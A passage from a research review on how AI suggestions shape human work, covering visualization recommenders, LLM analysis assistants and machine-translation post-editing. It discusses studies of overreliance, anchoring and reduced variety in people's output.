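The number of hand-built charts fell by 32% on the happiness data and by 13% on the bank data. Li and colleagues conclude that analysts rely more on suggestions when they don't know the data. The analysts' comments support this. One said of new datasets, "I don't know where to start", while another used the suggestions in the bank data as a quick check on patterns she already knew.

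The numbers are weaker evidence. Every analyst explored the happiness data first, so they came to the bank data with half an hour more practice, and the novelty of the suggestions may have worn off. Also, a p-value of .03 on one dataset and .081 on the other doesn't show that the two falls differ, and Li and colleagues don't report a direct comparison. They did find that analysts spent significantly longer browsing suggestions for the happiness data, but the order of the datasets could explain that too.

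Familiarity with the data may also affect how carefully people check suggestions. According to Li and colleagues, analysts who knew the data questioned whether an auto-insight made sense, while those with only a vague idea of what they were looking for enjoyed interesting patterns without asking whether they were right. If so, analysts are most likely to accept chance patterns when they know least. But one analyst reported trying to find out why TurboVis had recommended particular patterns in the happiness data. The experiment can't show how often people accepted bad suggestions, because the researchers didn't plant any.

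The analysts also said their goals affected whether they wanted suggestions. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer no suggestions) to 7 (strongly prefer suggestions), they averaged 5.89 for open exploration and 3.8 for investigating a specific question. The lower score is barely below the midpoint of 4, though Li and colleagues describe it as a preference for working without suggestions. The analysts rated suggestions about equally useful in both situations (6.11 and 6.06 out of 7). These ratings come from a final questionnaire, since the researchers never assigned a specific question to investigate.

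Other studies found a similar pattern. In the study by Lee and colleagues, nine of the 24 participants turned to recommendations for unfamiliar attributes, and six did so when they had run out of ideas. People with a specific hypothesis tended to build their own charts. In interviews for *Jupybara* (2025), analysts with a clear plan still wanted an AI assistant's help in carrying it out, while those who were unsure wanted the assistant to take more initiative.

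Some of the TurboVis analysts also valued working alone for its own sake. One described a sense of agency, saying that exploring without suggestions felt like "creating what I want". Another felt able to reason more without the recommendations, but was still glad that TurboVis had pointed out some outliers the analyst would probably not have found by intuition.

The number of hand-built charts fell most for the happiness data, where some analysts had little idea what to build. Without suggestions, they may have spent part of the session making charts for no particular reason. Losing those charts would matter less than losing one the analyst had already planned, such as the plot of acceleration against cylinders.

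## AI guidance in searching data: wider finds and some overreliance

Unlike TurboVis and Voyager 2, some programs learn from the suggestions a user picks and then suggest more of the same, which seems likely to narrow a search. Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, tested one such program on people searching a map for signs of an epidemic. People with guidance found slightly more kinds of symptoms than people without it, whereas the TurboVis analysts built somewhat fewer charts of their own when they had suggestions. The people with guidance also accepted some wrong suggestions, and showing them the program's reasons made no measurable difference.

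### How the program learns from early choices

Participants played investigators in a fictional city after a biochemical attack. A map showed 2,000 social media posts as dots. Participants could read a post by resting the mouse on its dot, search for words, and tag any post about illness. They had up to ten minutes.

The task had two versions. In the easy one, the posts dated from around the start of the epidemic, and roughly 36% were about illness. In the hard one, the posts covered three weeks, and only about 9% were about illness. Of the 392 people in the analysis, 85 worked without AI. For everyone else, the program highlighted ten posts once they had tagged three, then picked a new set of ten after each further choice.

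To pick suggestions, the program turns every post into a list of 300 numbers, so that posts with similar wording are close together. A post counts as relevant if the user tags it and as irrelevant if the user rejects it as a suggestion. A nearest-neighbor classifier then estimates how likely each remaining post is to be relevant, based on the labels of the posts closest to it. The program suggests the ten posts most likely to be relevant next.

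Suppose the first three posts a user tags all mention a cough. The closest posts will probably mention coughs too. The user tags some of them, and posts about coughs rise further in the ranking. A post about stomach pain may have no labeled neighbors, so it stays near the bottom. The program's search is also "greedy", meaning it always suggests the posts that currently look most relevant. It doesn't set aside any suggestions for posts it can't yet classify, though the user's reaction to those might reveal a new topic to search.

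The program may be less likely to get stuck on one symptom because its classifier uses up to 180 neighbors for each post, or 9% of the map. Sick people may also mention a cough and a fever in the same post, which would lead the program from one symptom to the next.

### Two more symptoms

People with guidance tagged significantly more posts about illness than people without it. They found a median of 16 different symptoms, compared with 14. This difference is statistically significant but small, as guidance accounts for about 2% of the variation between participants (effect size .02).

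On average, then, the program did not keep people near their first finds. But people may have found the two extra symptoms only because they worked faster. Someone who tags more posts will usually come across more symptoms, even if the posts are no more varied. Ha and colleagues don't compare people who tagged the same number of posts, so the program could have made each set of ten posts less varied and still raised the total number of symptoms found.

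The two groups also covered similar parts of the city, though people without guidance leaned somewhat more toward the lower right corner. This comparison comes from maps of where each group looked in the hard task, and the paper reports no statistical test. A map that combines more than 150 people can look evenly covered even if each person stayed in one district. Ha and colleagues similarly caution that the variety they observed could reflect the "wisdom of the crowd", which a single analyst doesn't have.

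Among participants with guidance, those who used more suggestions tended to find more symptoms, with a correlation of .312. (The paper reports the same figure for the correlation between usage and trust on the easy task, so one of the two may be an error.) Participants weren't assigned to use more or fewer suggestions, so the correlation doesn't show that using them led people to find more symptoms. People who put more effort into the task may have both used more suggestions and found more symptoms.

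A more basic limit is that participants knew from the start what kind of thing to look for, and the program was good at finding more of it. An analyst exploring a new dataset also has to decide what is worth looking for. Suppose a participant had noticed that many sick people worked near the same river. To check this, they would have needed to read posts about the river, which a program trained on posts about illness would be unlikely to suggest.

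Even within the task, the number of symptoms found measures how broadly participants explored, not how much they explored on their own initiative. To find a post about "the sweats" with the search box, a participant has to think of the word. With guidance, the map may highlight the post without the participant thinking of it. After the search, participants also gave their own ideas about how the disease spread, whether the authorities had contained it and which areas it had hit hardest. Those answers might have shown whether guidance affected people's hypotheses, but Ha and colleagues don't report how the answers compared with and without guidance.

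### How often people accepted wrong suggestions

Ha and colleagues measured reliance on the program with two fractions. In the first, labeling means either tagging a post or marking a suggestion as irrelevant.

**Suggestion usage** = labels given to posts on the current list of suggestions ÷ all labels given after the first three

**Overreliance** = accepted suggestions that had nothing to do with illness ÷ all accepted suggestions

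For example, a participant labels 43 posts. The first three don't count because the program hadn't suggested anything yet. If the program suggested 20 of the other 40, usage is 50%. If she tagged all 20 as illness but one was about a football match, overreliance is 5%.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on the map that were about illness | about 36% | about 9% |
| Average suggestion usage | 50% | 57% |
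| Accepted suggestions that were irrelevant | 1.45% | 2.97% |

People used suggestions significantly more on the hard task, even though the program was less accurate there. This may have been sensible, because only about one post in eleven on the hard map was about illness, so even a less accurate list saves a lot of time over opening posts at random. On the easy map, more than one post in three was relevant. Participants also reported slightly less trust in the program on the hard task, so greater trust doesn't seem to explain why they used it more.

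The rate of overreliance was low in both versions but about twice as high on the hard task. Ha and colleagues take this as a sign that people depend too much on AI when a task is difficult. However, the rate would have risen even if people had been equally careful. Suppose someone accepts every good suggestion and one in five bad ones. If 5 of 100 suggestions are bad, one of the 96 she accepts is bad, or about 1%. If 10 are bad, two of the 92 she accepts are bad, or about 2%. One would need to know what share of the bad suggestions people accepted to tell whether they were less careful or the program made worse suggestions.

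Labeling errors also matter at rates this low, since one or two mislabeled posts per hundred would be enough to distort a rate of 1.45%. The dataset had no labels showing which posts were about illness. One researcher read the 1,642 different posts that participants had tagged and sorted them by hand, and the team then used word stems to label the rest. They found some mistakes in spot checks and corrected them.

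### Showing the program's reasons

Some participants saw each suggestion as a plain dot. Others also saw a keyword, the program's confidence as a percentage, or both. The keyword was the word whose removal would most reduce the post's estimated relevance. These details were meant to help people follow good suggestions more readily and catch bad ones more often.

Neither the keyword nor the confidence score had a detectable effect on usage, overreliance or trust. This may be because most people already trusted the program (71% agreed or strongly agreed that they did) and there was little overreliance to prevent. Participants could also read the whole post just by moving the mouse, which told them more than a single keyword could. Explanations may be more useful when a suggestion is hard to check.

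The experiment had about 38 people in each combination of task and display, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only two simple kinds of explanation, so it gives little evidence about remedies that change when or how suggestions appear.

### What people look for in a recommendation

An earlier study, *Vis Ex Machina* (Zehrung, Correll and colleagues, 2021), suggests that people care more about the subject of a recommendation than about who made it. The researchers asked 114 people to prepare a pitch for a new film. Participants first chose the five they most wanted to see from a list of 15 attributes, such as budget, genre and profit. They then compared two panels of six charts each, one labelled "Human-Curated" and the other "Algorithmically-Generated". The researchers had made both panels and assigned the labels at random.

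Beforehand, 60% of participants said they preferred song recommendations from humans, and only 15% preferred algorithms. But they then chose the panel labeled as human about as often as the one labeled as algorithmic. Among people who had preferred humans, 58% chose the panel labeled as human, so the earlier preference had at most a weak effect on their choice.

The attributes in the charts seemed to matter more. The more one panel exceeded the other in the attributes a person had chosen, the higher the person tended to rate it by comparison. This pattern appears only when comparing the two panels each person saw, since the panels' average ratings were similar. The study was exploratory and included no significance tests, but people's written explanations are consistent with this pattern. Of 112 explanations, 60 concerned the data or the charts and 22 concerned trust in humans or algorithms.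 One participant chose the algorithm's panel because the human one "may have some mistakes in it".

The source did seem to matter to about 14% of participants, who stuck with the kind they had preferred even though its panel scored lower for relevance to their interests.

The preference for familiar attributes is mixed evidence on narrowing. It suggests that people don't accept charts just because an algorithm recommends them, but also that they favor charts about subjects they have already chosen, much as users of Frontier preferred suggestions that kept the fields of their current chart. A recommender that learns from such ratings could end up showing people mostly what they already wanted to see. The preference may be weaker in ordinary use, because these participants had listed their favorite attributes only minutes before, which probably primed them to look for those.

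### Language-model assistants and the questions people ask

Language models can suggest questions and explanations as well as posts or charts. Few experiments record which questions, hypotheses or analyses people try with a language model's help, and fewer compare them with what people try on their own.

The best recent experiment on what people ask for used documents instead of a dataset. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, gave 800 people 15 minutes to prepare for a negotiation. The participants represented an aid organization that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp, and a local militia member controlled access. They had 15 documents to work from, with one of four kinds of help:

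- *No AI*: the documents and a place for notes.
- *Open chat*: an assistant that had all the documents.
- *Finished analysis*: the assistant, plus a complete AI analysis laid out in a template that negotiators use.
- *Step-by-step analysis*: the assistant and the same template, which started empty and filled up as the person chatted.

Ma and colleagues sorted 2,992 messages to the assistant by purpose and counted how many of four kinds of analysis each person asked for: the aid organization's position, the other side's position, a comparison of the two, and a strategy. Because some people wrote much more than others, they also repeatedly sampled three messages from each person who had sent at least three. On average, these samples covered 1.68 kinds of analysis with the step-by-step version, 0.91 with open chat and 0.88 with the finished analysis. In open chat, people mostly asked for summaries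 and explanations of the documents.

People asked for a wider range of analysis when they built it step by step than when they received it whole. This doesn't necessarily mean that the finished analysis stopped them from thinking of questions, because it had already covered much of what they might have asked, and 37% of the people who received it never used the assistant. The step-by-step version also pointed out a part of the template that needed more work, which may have prompted some of the extra questions.

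The experiment also does not show whether any of the assistants narrowed people's thinking compared with working alone, because people without AI had nobody to send questions to and so left no record of what they wondered about. Their written preparation covered 3.65 percentage points less of what expert negotiators considered important than the average for people with AI. The scores for the finished and step-by-step versions did not differ significantly, despite the large difference in what people asked.

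People's sense of agency didn't reflect that difference either. Participants rated their control over their preparation at an average of between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7, whichever kind of help they had, and even with none. They also rarely questioned the assistant, asking it to check, defend or correct a claim in only 2.4% of messages.

Experiments with actual datasets are much smaller. *ProactiveVA* (2025) describes an assistant that tracks how someone uses a data display and offers help when they seem stuck. Ten postgraduate students used it for 15 minutes to look for public safety events in a stream of messages. They reported about four events each, compared with about two in an earlier study without the assistant. On average, they put eight of the assistant's suggestions into their notes and added five notes of their own.

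The comparison is weak because the two groups took part at different times and people were not randomly assigned to them. It is also unclear whether people working alone would have written more than five notes of their own. One participant followed the assistant at first but later had more ideas and took the lead, using it mainly to summarize data. If that is common, a short session may exaggerate how much people depend on suggestions.

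An assistant can also steer people away from what they have already seen. The recommender in *Intelligent Drill-Down* gives more weight to filters that would reveal new groups of data and to columns the user hasn't used yet, though it also favors columns that fit the user's apparent interests. Users explored slightly more views with the fuller set of suggestions, but the researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how long the system took to generate results, so it is poor evidence of wider thinking.

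In a separate test of the same system, 14% of the insights GPT-5 generated contained made-up information. An analyst may need several charts to check a written insight, whereas participants in the epidemic study could check a suggestion by reading one short post. The low rate of overreliance in that study may therefore not apply to assistants that write out conclusions.

*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) raises the possibility that an assistant reduces how much of the data people see, because they stick to specific questions they expect it to answer. Its participants used an assistant called LinkQ to query a knowledge graph, a dataset of things and the links between them. Some took an empty answer to mean that the data contained nothing on the subject, although the assistant might have misunderstood the question. Users of Frontier made a similar mistake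 when they treated a list of charts as complete. The paper does not directly compare how much of the data people see with and without a language model, leaving that to future work.

Studies of text analysis offer somewhat more direct evidence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which analysts listed the topics in a set of texts. Those who saw a language model's list anchored on it, so their lists differed from those of analysts who hadn't seen it. The paper also cites research in which people agreed more on how to label texts when an AI suggested labels. Both results suggest that seeing a model's answer changes what people come up with. But a different list isn't necessarily narrower, and agreement is often the goal when several people label the same texts.

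If many analysts use the same model, their work could also become more alike. *Automating the Path* (2025), a research agenda for AI and visualization, warns that guidance may lead all analysts to follow the same standard approach instead of using their own expertise. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites several earlier papers that predict researchers' analytical choices will become more similar as they rely more on one model. Its own experiment tests AI agents that carry out whole studies, so it doesn't measure how using an assistant affects people's choices.

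The methods for measuring this in people already exist. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses with AI agents on three datasets and extracted the choices made in each, from exploring the data to selecting a statistical model. Researchers could extract the same kinds of choices from the work of people with and without an assistant. The map in *Ptolemy* could show how different two steps are, because it positions each step by the data and operations it uses. Two differently worded questions that lead to the same view of the data land in the same spot. So far, the map has been compared only with other layouts.

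*Intent Graph* (Yang and Barrett, 2026) describes a system in which an analyst and a language model break a vague question into a branching set of concrete analyses. The analyst can see which branches they have explored, go back and try others. A log of those branches would nearly be a record of the questions people tried. Yang and Barrett have designed a user study of how the system affects analysts' reasoning, but the paper reports no results.

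## Machine translation: full drafts and suggestions that follow the translator

The effect of suggestions is easier to study in translation than in solo data exploration, where people leave little record of the questions they considered. Researchers can give several translators the same sentence, show a machine translation to only some of them, and compare the resulting texts. In these comparisons, translators who see the machine's draft choose wording closer to it. The loss of variety is usually modest, and in the best-known early experiment the translations improved.

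A translator has less to explore than an analyst because the original text fixes the meaning, leaving only the wording open. But a sentence may still have dozens of good translations. Narrowing here means a translator considers fewer of them, or many translators end up with the same ones.

Most of the research is about post-editing, in which the translator corrects a complete machine translation. A smaller part is about interactive machine translation, in which suggestions update to fit what the translator has typed so far.

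### The 2013 post-editing experiment

Early evidence on post-editing was mixed. The software company Autodesk reported large time savings, but some other studies found more errors, and many translators disliked the work. Green, Heer and Manning therefore ran a controlled experiment with professional translators, reported in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation* (2013).

The researchers hired 16 translators for each of three languages: Arabic, French and German. Everyone translated the same 27 English sentences, which came from Wikipedia articles on subjects such as schizophrenia and the 1896 Olympics. The researchers randomized which sentences came with a Google Translate draft in the text box, which the translator could edit or delete. The box was empty for the other sentences. They collected 432 translations per language.

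Post-editing was significantly faster in all three languages. Crowd workers compared the quality of each sentence's translations two at a time and ranked the post-edited ones significantly higher in all three languages, though the evidence was weaker for German.

Crowd workers are not expert judges, and they saw each sentence separately, so their rankings are weak evidence of how a whole article reads. The rankings also don't measure how similar the translations are to each other. If every post-editor used the same good phrase, each could still rank above an unaided translator who chose a clumsier one.

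The draft also changed how people worked. Translators without one read the sentence, typed a translation and then revised it, but these phases ran together when they had a draft. They also typed and clicked less with a draft, and their pauses were fewer but longer and took up more of the total time. Green and colleagues describe post-editing as more passive than translating without a draft.

Those pauses are hard to interpret, because a translator who stops typing may be weighing several wordings or just reading the draft. An earlier eye-tracking study that the paper cites suggests that drafts reduce mental effort. Pupils tend to widen with effort, and the translators' pupils were widest when they worked without a suggested translation.

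### Edit distance and priming

Green and colleagues also tested whether the draft primed the translators. They measured *edit distance*, the number of changes it takes to turn one text into another, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces a word or swaps two neighboring words.

The paper gives an example from the article on schizophrenia, where the English reads "The latter may range from loss of train of thought". The last row below is an invented translation by someone who never saw the draft.

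| Version | French text | Changes from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Machine draft | Celui-ci peut aller de la perte d'un train de la pensée | 0 |
| Post-edited | Ceux-ci peuvent aller de la perte du fil de la pensée | 4 |
| Unaided (invented) | Ces troubles vont d'une simple perte du fil des idées | 10 |

The machine translated "train" literally, as a railway train. The post-editor replaced it with *fil* (thread), made the subject and verb plural, and left the rest unchanged. The invented translation conveys much the same meaning but shares only one word with the draft.

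In all three languages, post-edited translations were significantly closer to the machine's draft than unaided ones were. Unaided translators never saw the draft, so their distance from it shows how much two independent translations of a sentence differ. Because the sentences that came with a draft were chosen at random, the draft itself must have caused the extra closeness.

This is good evidence that the draft influenced the wording, but not that it did harm. A translator who receives a good sentence should keep it. Edit distance is the same whether a translator considered three alternatives before keeping the draft or thought of none. Quality also rose, so keeping more of the machine's wording didn't make the average translation worse.

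The translators' final versions differed from both the drafts they were given and the unaided translations. Several translators pasted the draft elsewhere and used only parts of it, so Green and colleagues recommended keeping a full draft available for reference without letting it get in the way of typing.

### Suggestions that start from the translator's words

When a machine produces a full draft first, the translator reacts to it. Spence Green's dissertation, *Mixed-initiative natural language translation* (2014), presents Predictive Translation Memory, a program that lets the translator go first. It works like the phrase suggestions people see in ordinary writing, except that it also uses the original sentence.

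The program shows its best translation in gray beneath the original. As the translator types, the gray text changes to complete what they have written. A menu at the cursor offers up to four short continuations, and hovering over a word in the original shows possible translations. A keyboard shortcut inserts the whole completion, so a translator who uses it before typing anything ends up post-editing a full machine translation.

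To find its best translation, the program scores candidates and picks the one with the highest score. The score combines several kinds of evidence, such as how often certain phrases translate each other in the program's training texts. Green, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*, add one condition to this rule:

**Suggested translation** = the *e* with the highest score *w* · *φ*(*e*, *f*), among all *e* that begin with *h*

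Here *f* is the original sentence, *e* is a candidate translation and *h* is what the translator has typed so far. *φ*(*e*, *f*) is a list of numbers describing the candidate, and *w* is the weight given to each number. The program picks the highest-scoring translation that begins with the translator's own words. The researchers call this *prefix decoding*.

For example, the program first translated the French medical phrase *une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure* as "previous chemotherapy line". People in the experiment wrote the other candidate translations below, but the scores are invented.

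| Candidate | Score | Nothing typed | After "one" | After "one prior" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous chemotherapy line | 9 | **suggested** | ruled out | ruled out |
| one previous line of chemotherapy | 7 | possible | **suggested** | ruled out |
| one prior line of chemotherapy | 6 | possible | possible | **suggested** |
| one line of chemotherapy before | 5 | possible | possible | ruled out |

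Typing a single word is enough to remove the original draft. If the translator types a word the program would never have produced, the program adds makeshift rules that let any word in the source sentence correspond to it, and then completes the translation. The program therefore never blocks an unusual wording, but it doesn't propose one either, because it always shows the completion with the highest score.

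Green, Wang and colleagues compared this interactive mode with post-editing. Sixteen professionals translated from French into English and another 16 from English into German. Each language pair had about 3,000 words of software, medical and news text, slightly more than a normal day's work. Each translator used post-editing for some sentences and the interactive mode for others.

| | French to English | English to German |
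|---|---|---|
| Seconds per sentence, post-editing | 46.0 | 51.8 |
| Seconds per sentence, interactive | 54.6 | 63.3 |
| Difference in quality | Interactive better | No significant difference |

The gain in quality for French to English was small. Professional raters ranked the translations, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that an interactive translation had about a 53% chance of ranking above a post-edited one. Green and colleagues note that French to English is the easier pair for machines, so the interactive mode helped where the drafts were already fairly good.

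The interactive mode took 19% longer for French to English and 22% longer for English to German. Part of the difference may be due to lack of practice, since all the translators knew post-editing but none had used the interactive mode. Many thought they could have become just as fast, and the dissertation reports a significant learning curve.

Users of the data-cleaning tool Wrangler liked suggestions that followed a first move of their own, and Predictive Translation Memory applies the same idea to translation. Everyone in the 2014 experiment translated with machine help, so the results can show whether the interactive mode leaves translators freer than post-editing does, but not whether it leaves them as free as they would be working unaided.

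### How far translators moved from the first draft

If suggestions that follow the translator leave more room for their own wording, interactive translations should end up further from the machine's first draft. Green, Wang and colleagues measured this with HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate:

**HTER** = changes needed to turn the machine's draft into the translator's final version ÷ words in the final version

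Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one change, and so does moving a run of words. The draft of the sentence about schizophrenia needed four changes, and the post-edited version has eleven words, so the HTER is 4/11, or 36%. A draft that the translator accepts unchanged scores 0%.

| HTER | French to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Post-editing | 23.51% | 37.15% |
| Interactive | 24.14% | 39.55% |

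Translators moved slightly further from the draft in the interactive mode. For 20-word sentences, that is one extra change in every eight sentences for French to English, and one in every two for English to German. The paper reports no significance test for either difference.

Even a large difference would not prove that the translator came up with the extra words. HTER compares the final version with the first draft, but a translator using an interactive system sees many suggestions. Someone who types "one" and accepts "one previous line of chemotherapy" has moved away from the first draft but typed only one word.

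The interactive translators may have been more independent than the post-editors, or they may just have preferred another of the machine's suggestions to its first. To tell which, we would need to know how many words each translator typed and how many came from a menu or a completion. The program logged what users did, but *Human Effort and Machine Learnability* doesn't report these counts, or how often people used each aid.

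For French to English, translations further from the draft tended to get lower ratings. For English to German, where the drafts were worse, such translations tended to get higher ratings. Translators chose how much to edit, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the advice to leave good drafts alone and rewrite poor ones.

Translators also kept some individuality. The paper lists seven human versions of the chemotherapy phrase, with five different wordings, none of which matches the machine's draft. They include "one protocol of chemotherapy" and "one line or more of chemotherapy".

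In the second half of the paper, the researchers used such corrections to adjust the program's weights so that its drafts would need fewer changes, then tested it on other sentences from the same documents. With corrections from the interactive mode, HTER fell from 28.28% to 26.40% for French to English and from 44.05% to 42.35% for English to German. The German improvement came almost entirely from extra information in the interactive logs, such as which words in the two languages corresponded. Without that information, HTER fell only to 43.99%.

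After the adjustment, the program translated the chemotherapy phrase as "one line of chemotherapy before", as two of the seven translators had. This saves later translators some work, but they also start from a phrase that earlier colleagues happened to prefer. If an agency used one program that learned from everyone, its translators' wording could slowly converge. A program that learned from only one person would reinforce that person's habits. The experiment didn't test either possibility, since the program stayed the same while people used it.

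### Post-editese

Edit distance shows that translators follow the machine, but not what kind of language they produce. Other researchers have looked for *post-editese*, the traits that distinguish post-edited text from unaided translation. Toral's *Post-editese* (2019) compared the two in three existing datasets covering five translation directions.

One measure was the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. A lower ratio means more repetition.

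In every dataset and direction, unaided translation had the highest ratio and raw machine output had the lowest. Post-edited text was 1.2% to 4.8% below unaided translation, and machine output was 2.9% to 10.9% below it. Toral suggests that machines favor the translations most frequent in their training data. Post-editors restore some of the variety, but not all of it, because the draft primes them.

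Post-edited text also had a smaller share of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) and showed more traces of the original language. For example, its sentences were closer in length to the original sentences in five of six comparisons.

These datasets don't come from experiments, and some of the comparisons are unfair. In one dataset, professionals post-edited, while volunteers who may not have been professionals translated unaided. In another, the unaided translators worked from a Czech original, while the machine worked from a translation of it. The best comparison uses 1,000 news sentences translated from Chinese into English, with professionals doing both jobs. It also shows the largest fall in variety, 4.8%, so differences between professionals and volunteers can't explain the whole effect.

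A fall of a few percent may not matter, and it could improve a user manual, which should always call the same part by the same name. The ratio measures variety within a body of text, not between translators. Toral cites two studies in which post-editors differed less from one another than unaided translators did, in their choice of words (Carl and Schaeffer) and in their sentence structure (Bangalore and colleagues).

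Not everyone has found post-editese. Daems and colleagues (2017) asked translation students to pick out the post-edited news articles and trained a computer program to do the same using 55 features of the text. Neither the students nor the program could do it. This is consistent with Toral's results, because a difference of a few percent across thousands of words can be too small to detect in a single article.

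Readers don't consistently prefer either post-edited or unaided translations. In one study that Toral describes, 63% preferred the unaided translation of a software manual. In another, 49% of Spanish-speaking immigrants in Canada preferred post-edited library information and 42% preferred the unaided version.

### Fourteen ways to write "there are"

*Current evidence of post-editese* (Farrell, 2023) made the effect easier to see by tracking single expressions. Italian postgraduates translated one short English text from scratch and post-edited a draft of another produced by DeepL, a neural translation program. One text contained "there are" four times. The usual Italian translation is *ci sono*, and *vi sono* is more formal.

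| Italian for "there are" | DeepL's draft | Post-editors | Unaided translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ci sono* | 3 of 4 (75%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
| *vi sono* | 1 of 4 (25%) | 19 of 80 (24%) | 5 of 72 (7%) |
| Anything else | 0 of 4 | 9 of 80 (11%) | 31 of 72 (43%) |

The unaided translators used 14 different solutions, such as "one can find" and "we find", while the post-editors used seven. The post-editors used *vi sono* about as often as it appeared in the draft, though few people wrote it without the draft. *Ci sono* is correct, so each student's text may have been fine, and the narrowing shows up only when one compares the texts.

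Farrell chose "there are" because it had shown a strong effect in his 2017 and 2018 experiments, so it probably exaggerates the narrowing in a typical text. The difference was smaller for the word "people" in the other text. There, 7% of the post-editors' solutions differed from the two used in the draft, compared with 17% of the unaided translators'.

He also concludes that the effect has weakened. In 2018, he could tell six professionals' texts apart perfectly by counting *ci sono*. In the new experiment, the same method correctly identified about 72% of the unaided texts and 75% of the post-edited ones. Six texts are too few for a firm comparison, but DeepL's output had also become more varied. It translated "there are" as *ci sono* 90% of the time in the earlier experiment and 50% of the time in a similar test in 2023.

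Variety also depends on the program. When Farrell gave both programs a longer text with 72 uses of "there are", DeepL translated the phrase in eight different ways and Google Translate in three. In one of Toral's datasets, neural systems produced better translations than the older statistical ones but repeated words more, and so did the people who post-edited their output. *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) also cites research that found less variety in neural translations than in human ones, on three measures.

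### Retests with neural translation

The 2013 and 2014 experiments used statistical systems, which assembled translations from phrases in their training texts. Neural networks have since replaced them, and researchers have repeated some of the old tests.

Later studies have also found that post-editing saves time. For *DivEMT* (2022), 18 professionals translated English texts into six languages, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from one of two neural systems. Both systems' drafts made them faster in every language, though by very different amounts. With Google Translate, Dutch translators went from 13.6 to 28.7 words a minute, while Vietnamese translators went from 10.2 to only 13.0. Farrell's students also finished 40% to 48% sooner when they post-edited.

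Translators also keep more of the machine's wording in some languages than in others. Dutch and Italian translators left about a quarter of Google's sentences unchanged, while Ukrainian and Vietnamese translators left only about 3%. Any narrowing should therefore be strongest in languages the machine already handles well, because translators have the least reason to change those drafts.

A sentence from *DivEMT* shows how post-editing can lose a freer wording without anyone making a mistake. The English describes inland waterways as "a good theme to base a holiday around". The unaided Italian translator wrote *un ottimo punto di partenza*, an excellent starting point. The post-editor kept the machine's *un buon tema*, a good theme, and corrected the verb that followed. But the Vietnamese post-editor rewrote the sentence to say that a trip by inland waterway is not a bad idea for a holiday.

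Neither *DivEMT* nor Farrell's experiment compared the quality of the finished translations, so neither retested the 2013 finding that drafts improve it. Many other studies rate post-edited text as equal or better, but Toral points out that they usually just count errors. An error count would not show that a correct text is monotonous.

Interactive translation may no longer be slow. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) report in *Smarter edits* that explicit alternatives made translators more productive in later experiments, some with interactive neural systems. But productivity doesn't measure how many of the words are the translator's own, so the main uncertainty from 2014 remains.

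### Error highlights and suggested edits

As drafts improve, their remaining errors become harder to spot, so some newer programs highlight words that may be wrong. This could help translators catch errors, but it could also lead them to neglect the rest of the text.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested such highlights with 42 professionals. In the main task, 12 translators per language post-edited machine translations of social media posts and medical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. In each language, three translators saw no highlights, and three saw highlights on passages that at least two of three other professionals had changed. The other six saw one of two kinds of automatic highlights.

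The highlights based on other professionals' changes were the most accurate. To measure the effect of seeing them, the researchers also checked how often translators without highlights edited the same passages. The figures below for unmarked text are derived from the ratios they published.

| Share of text that translators edited | Highlights visible | Highlights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, marked text | 37% | 18% |
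| Italian, unmarked text | 8% | 3% |
| Dutch, marked text | 26% | 28% |
| Dutch, unmarked text | 6% | 11% |

Italian translators who saw highlights edited more of both the marked and the unmarked text. Dutch translators edited the marked passages about as often whether or not the highlights were visible, but they edited the rest only about half as often when they could see them. They may have taken the lack of a highlight as a sign that the text was fine.

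This is only a possible explanation, because each figure comes from just three translators, who may have had different habits to begin with. The skipped edits may also have been unnecessary. Dutch translators with these highlights did leave more errors on average than those without any (120 against 101), but those with one of the automatic kinds of highlight left fewer (84).

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, for example by reversing the meaning of a sentence. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors. Yet most said afterward that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

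Van Tellingen and colleagues found a similar benefit in a smaller experiment. Eight professionals post-edited English-to-Dutch translations of eight short texts, each with two serious planted errors. They worked in four ways: with no extra help, with either of two kinds of highlights, or with highlights and a suggested correction.

| Type of help | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
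| Highlights from a program that looks for errors | 90.6% |
| Highlights on words that a language model would change | 90.6% |
| The same highlights, plus the language model's corrections | 84.4% |

With no extra help, professionals left more than a third of the planted errors uncorrected. This is overreliance on the draft, though a missing "not" in a fluent sentence is also harder to catch than an irrelevant post in the epidemic study.

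The benefit of highlights is probably smaller in ordinary use than in the study, because the programs detected only 10 or 11 of the 16 planted errors and the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If highlights lead some translators to check unmarked text less carefully, those translators could miss more of the errors that a program fails to detect.

None of the extra help made the translators measurably faster or improved overall quality. The experiment had eight translators and one expert rater, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Most translators nevertheless preferred suggested corrections to highlights alone, which several found distracting.

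A suggested correction may also widen the choice of wording by adding an alternative to the one in the draft. For "find out", the draft had *ontdekken* (discover) and the suggestion was the more colloquial *erachter komen*. Three translators said the suggestions helped them come up with solutions, and two said the suggestions gave more variety in wording.

On average, the translators accepted 49% of the suggestions, but individual rates ranged from 27% to 77%. They accepted 60% in medical texts and only 37% in news, where the language is more varied and idiomatic. They also wanted to be able to switch the suggestions off. *CHORUS* (2026) describes a more automated system, in which several language-model agents help with a translation while a professional oversees the result.

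A second wording gives a translator more to choose from, but translators as a group may not produce more varied work, because the program offers everyone the same alternative. Van Tellingen and colleagues didn't measure whether suggestions made the eight translators' versions more alike or more varied, but they have published all eight versions of every text, so other researchers could check.

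## Autocomplete in writing: shorter, more predictable and more similar text

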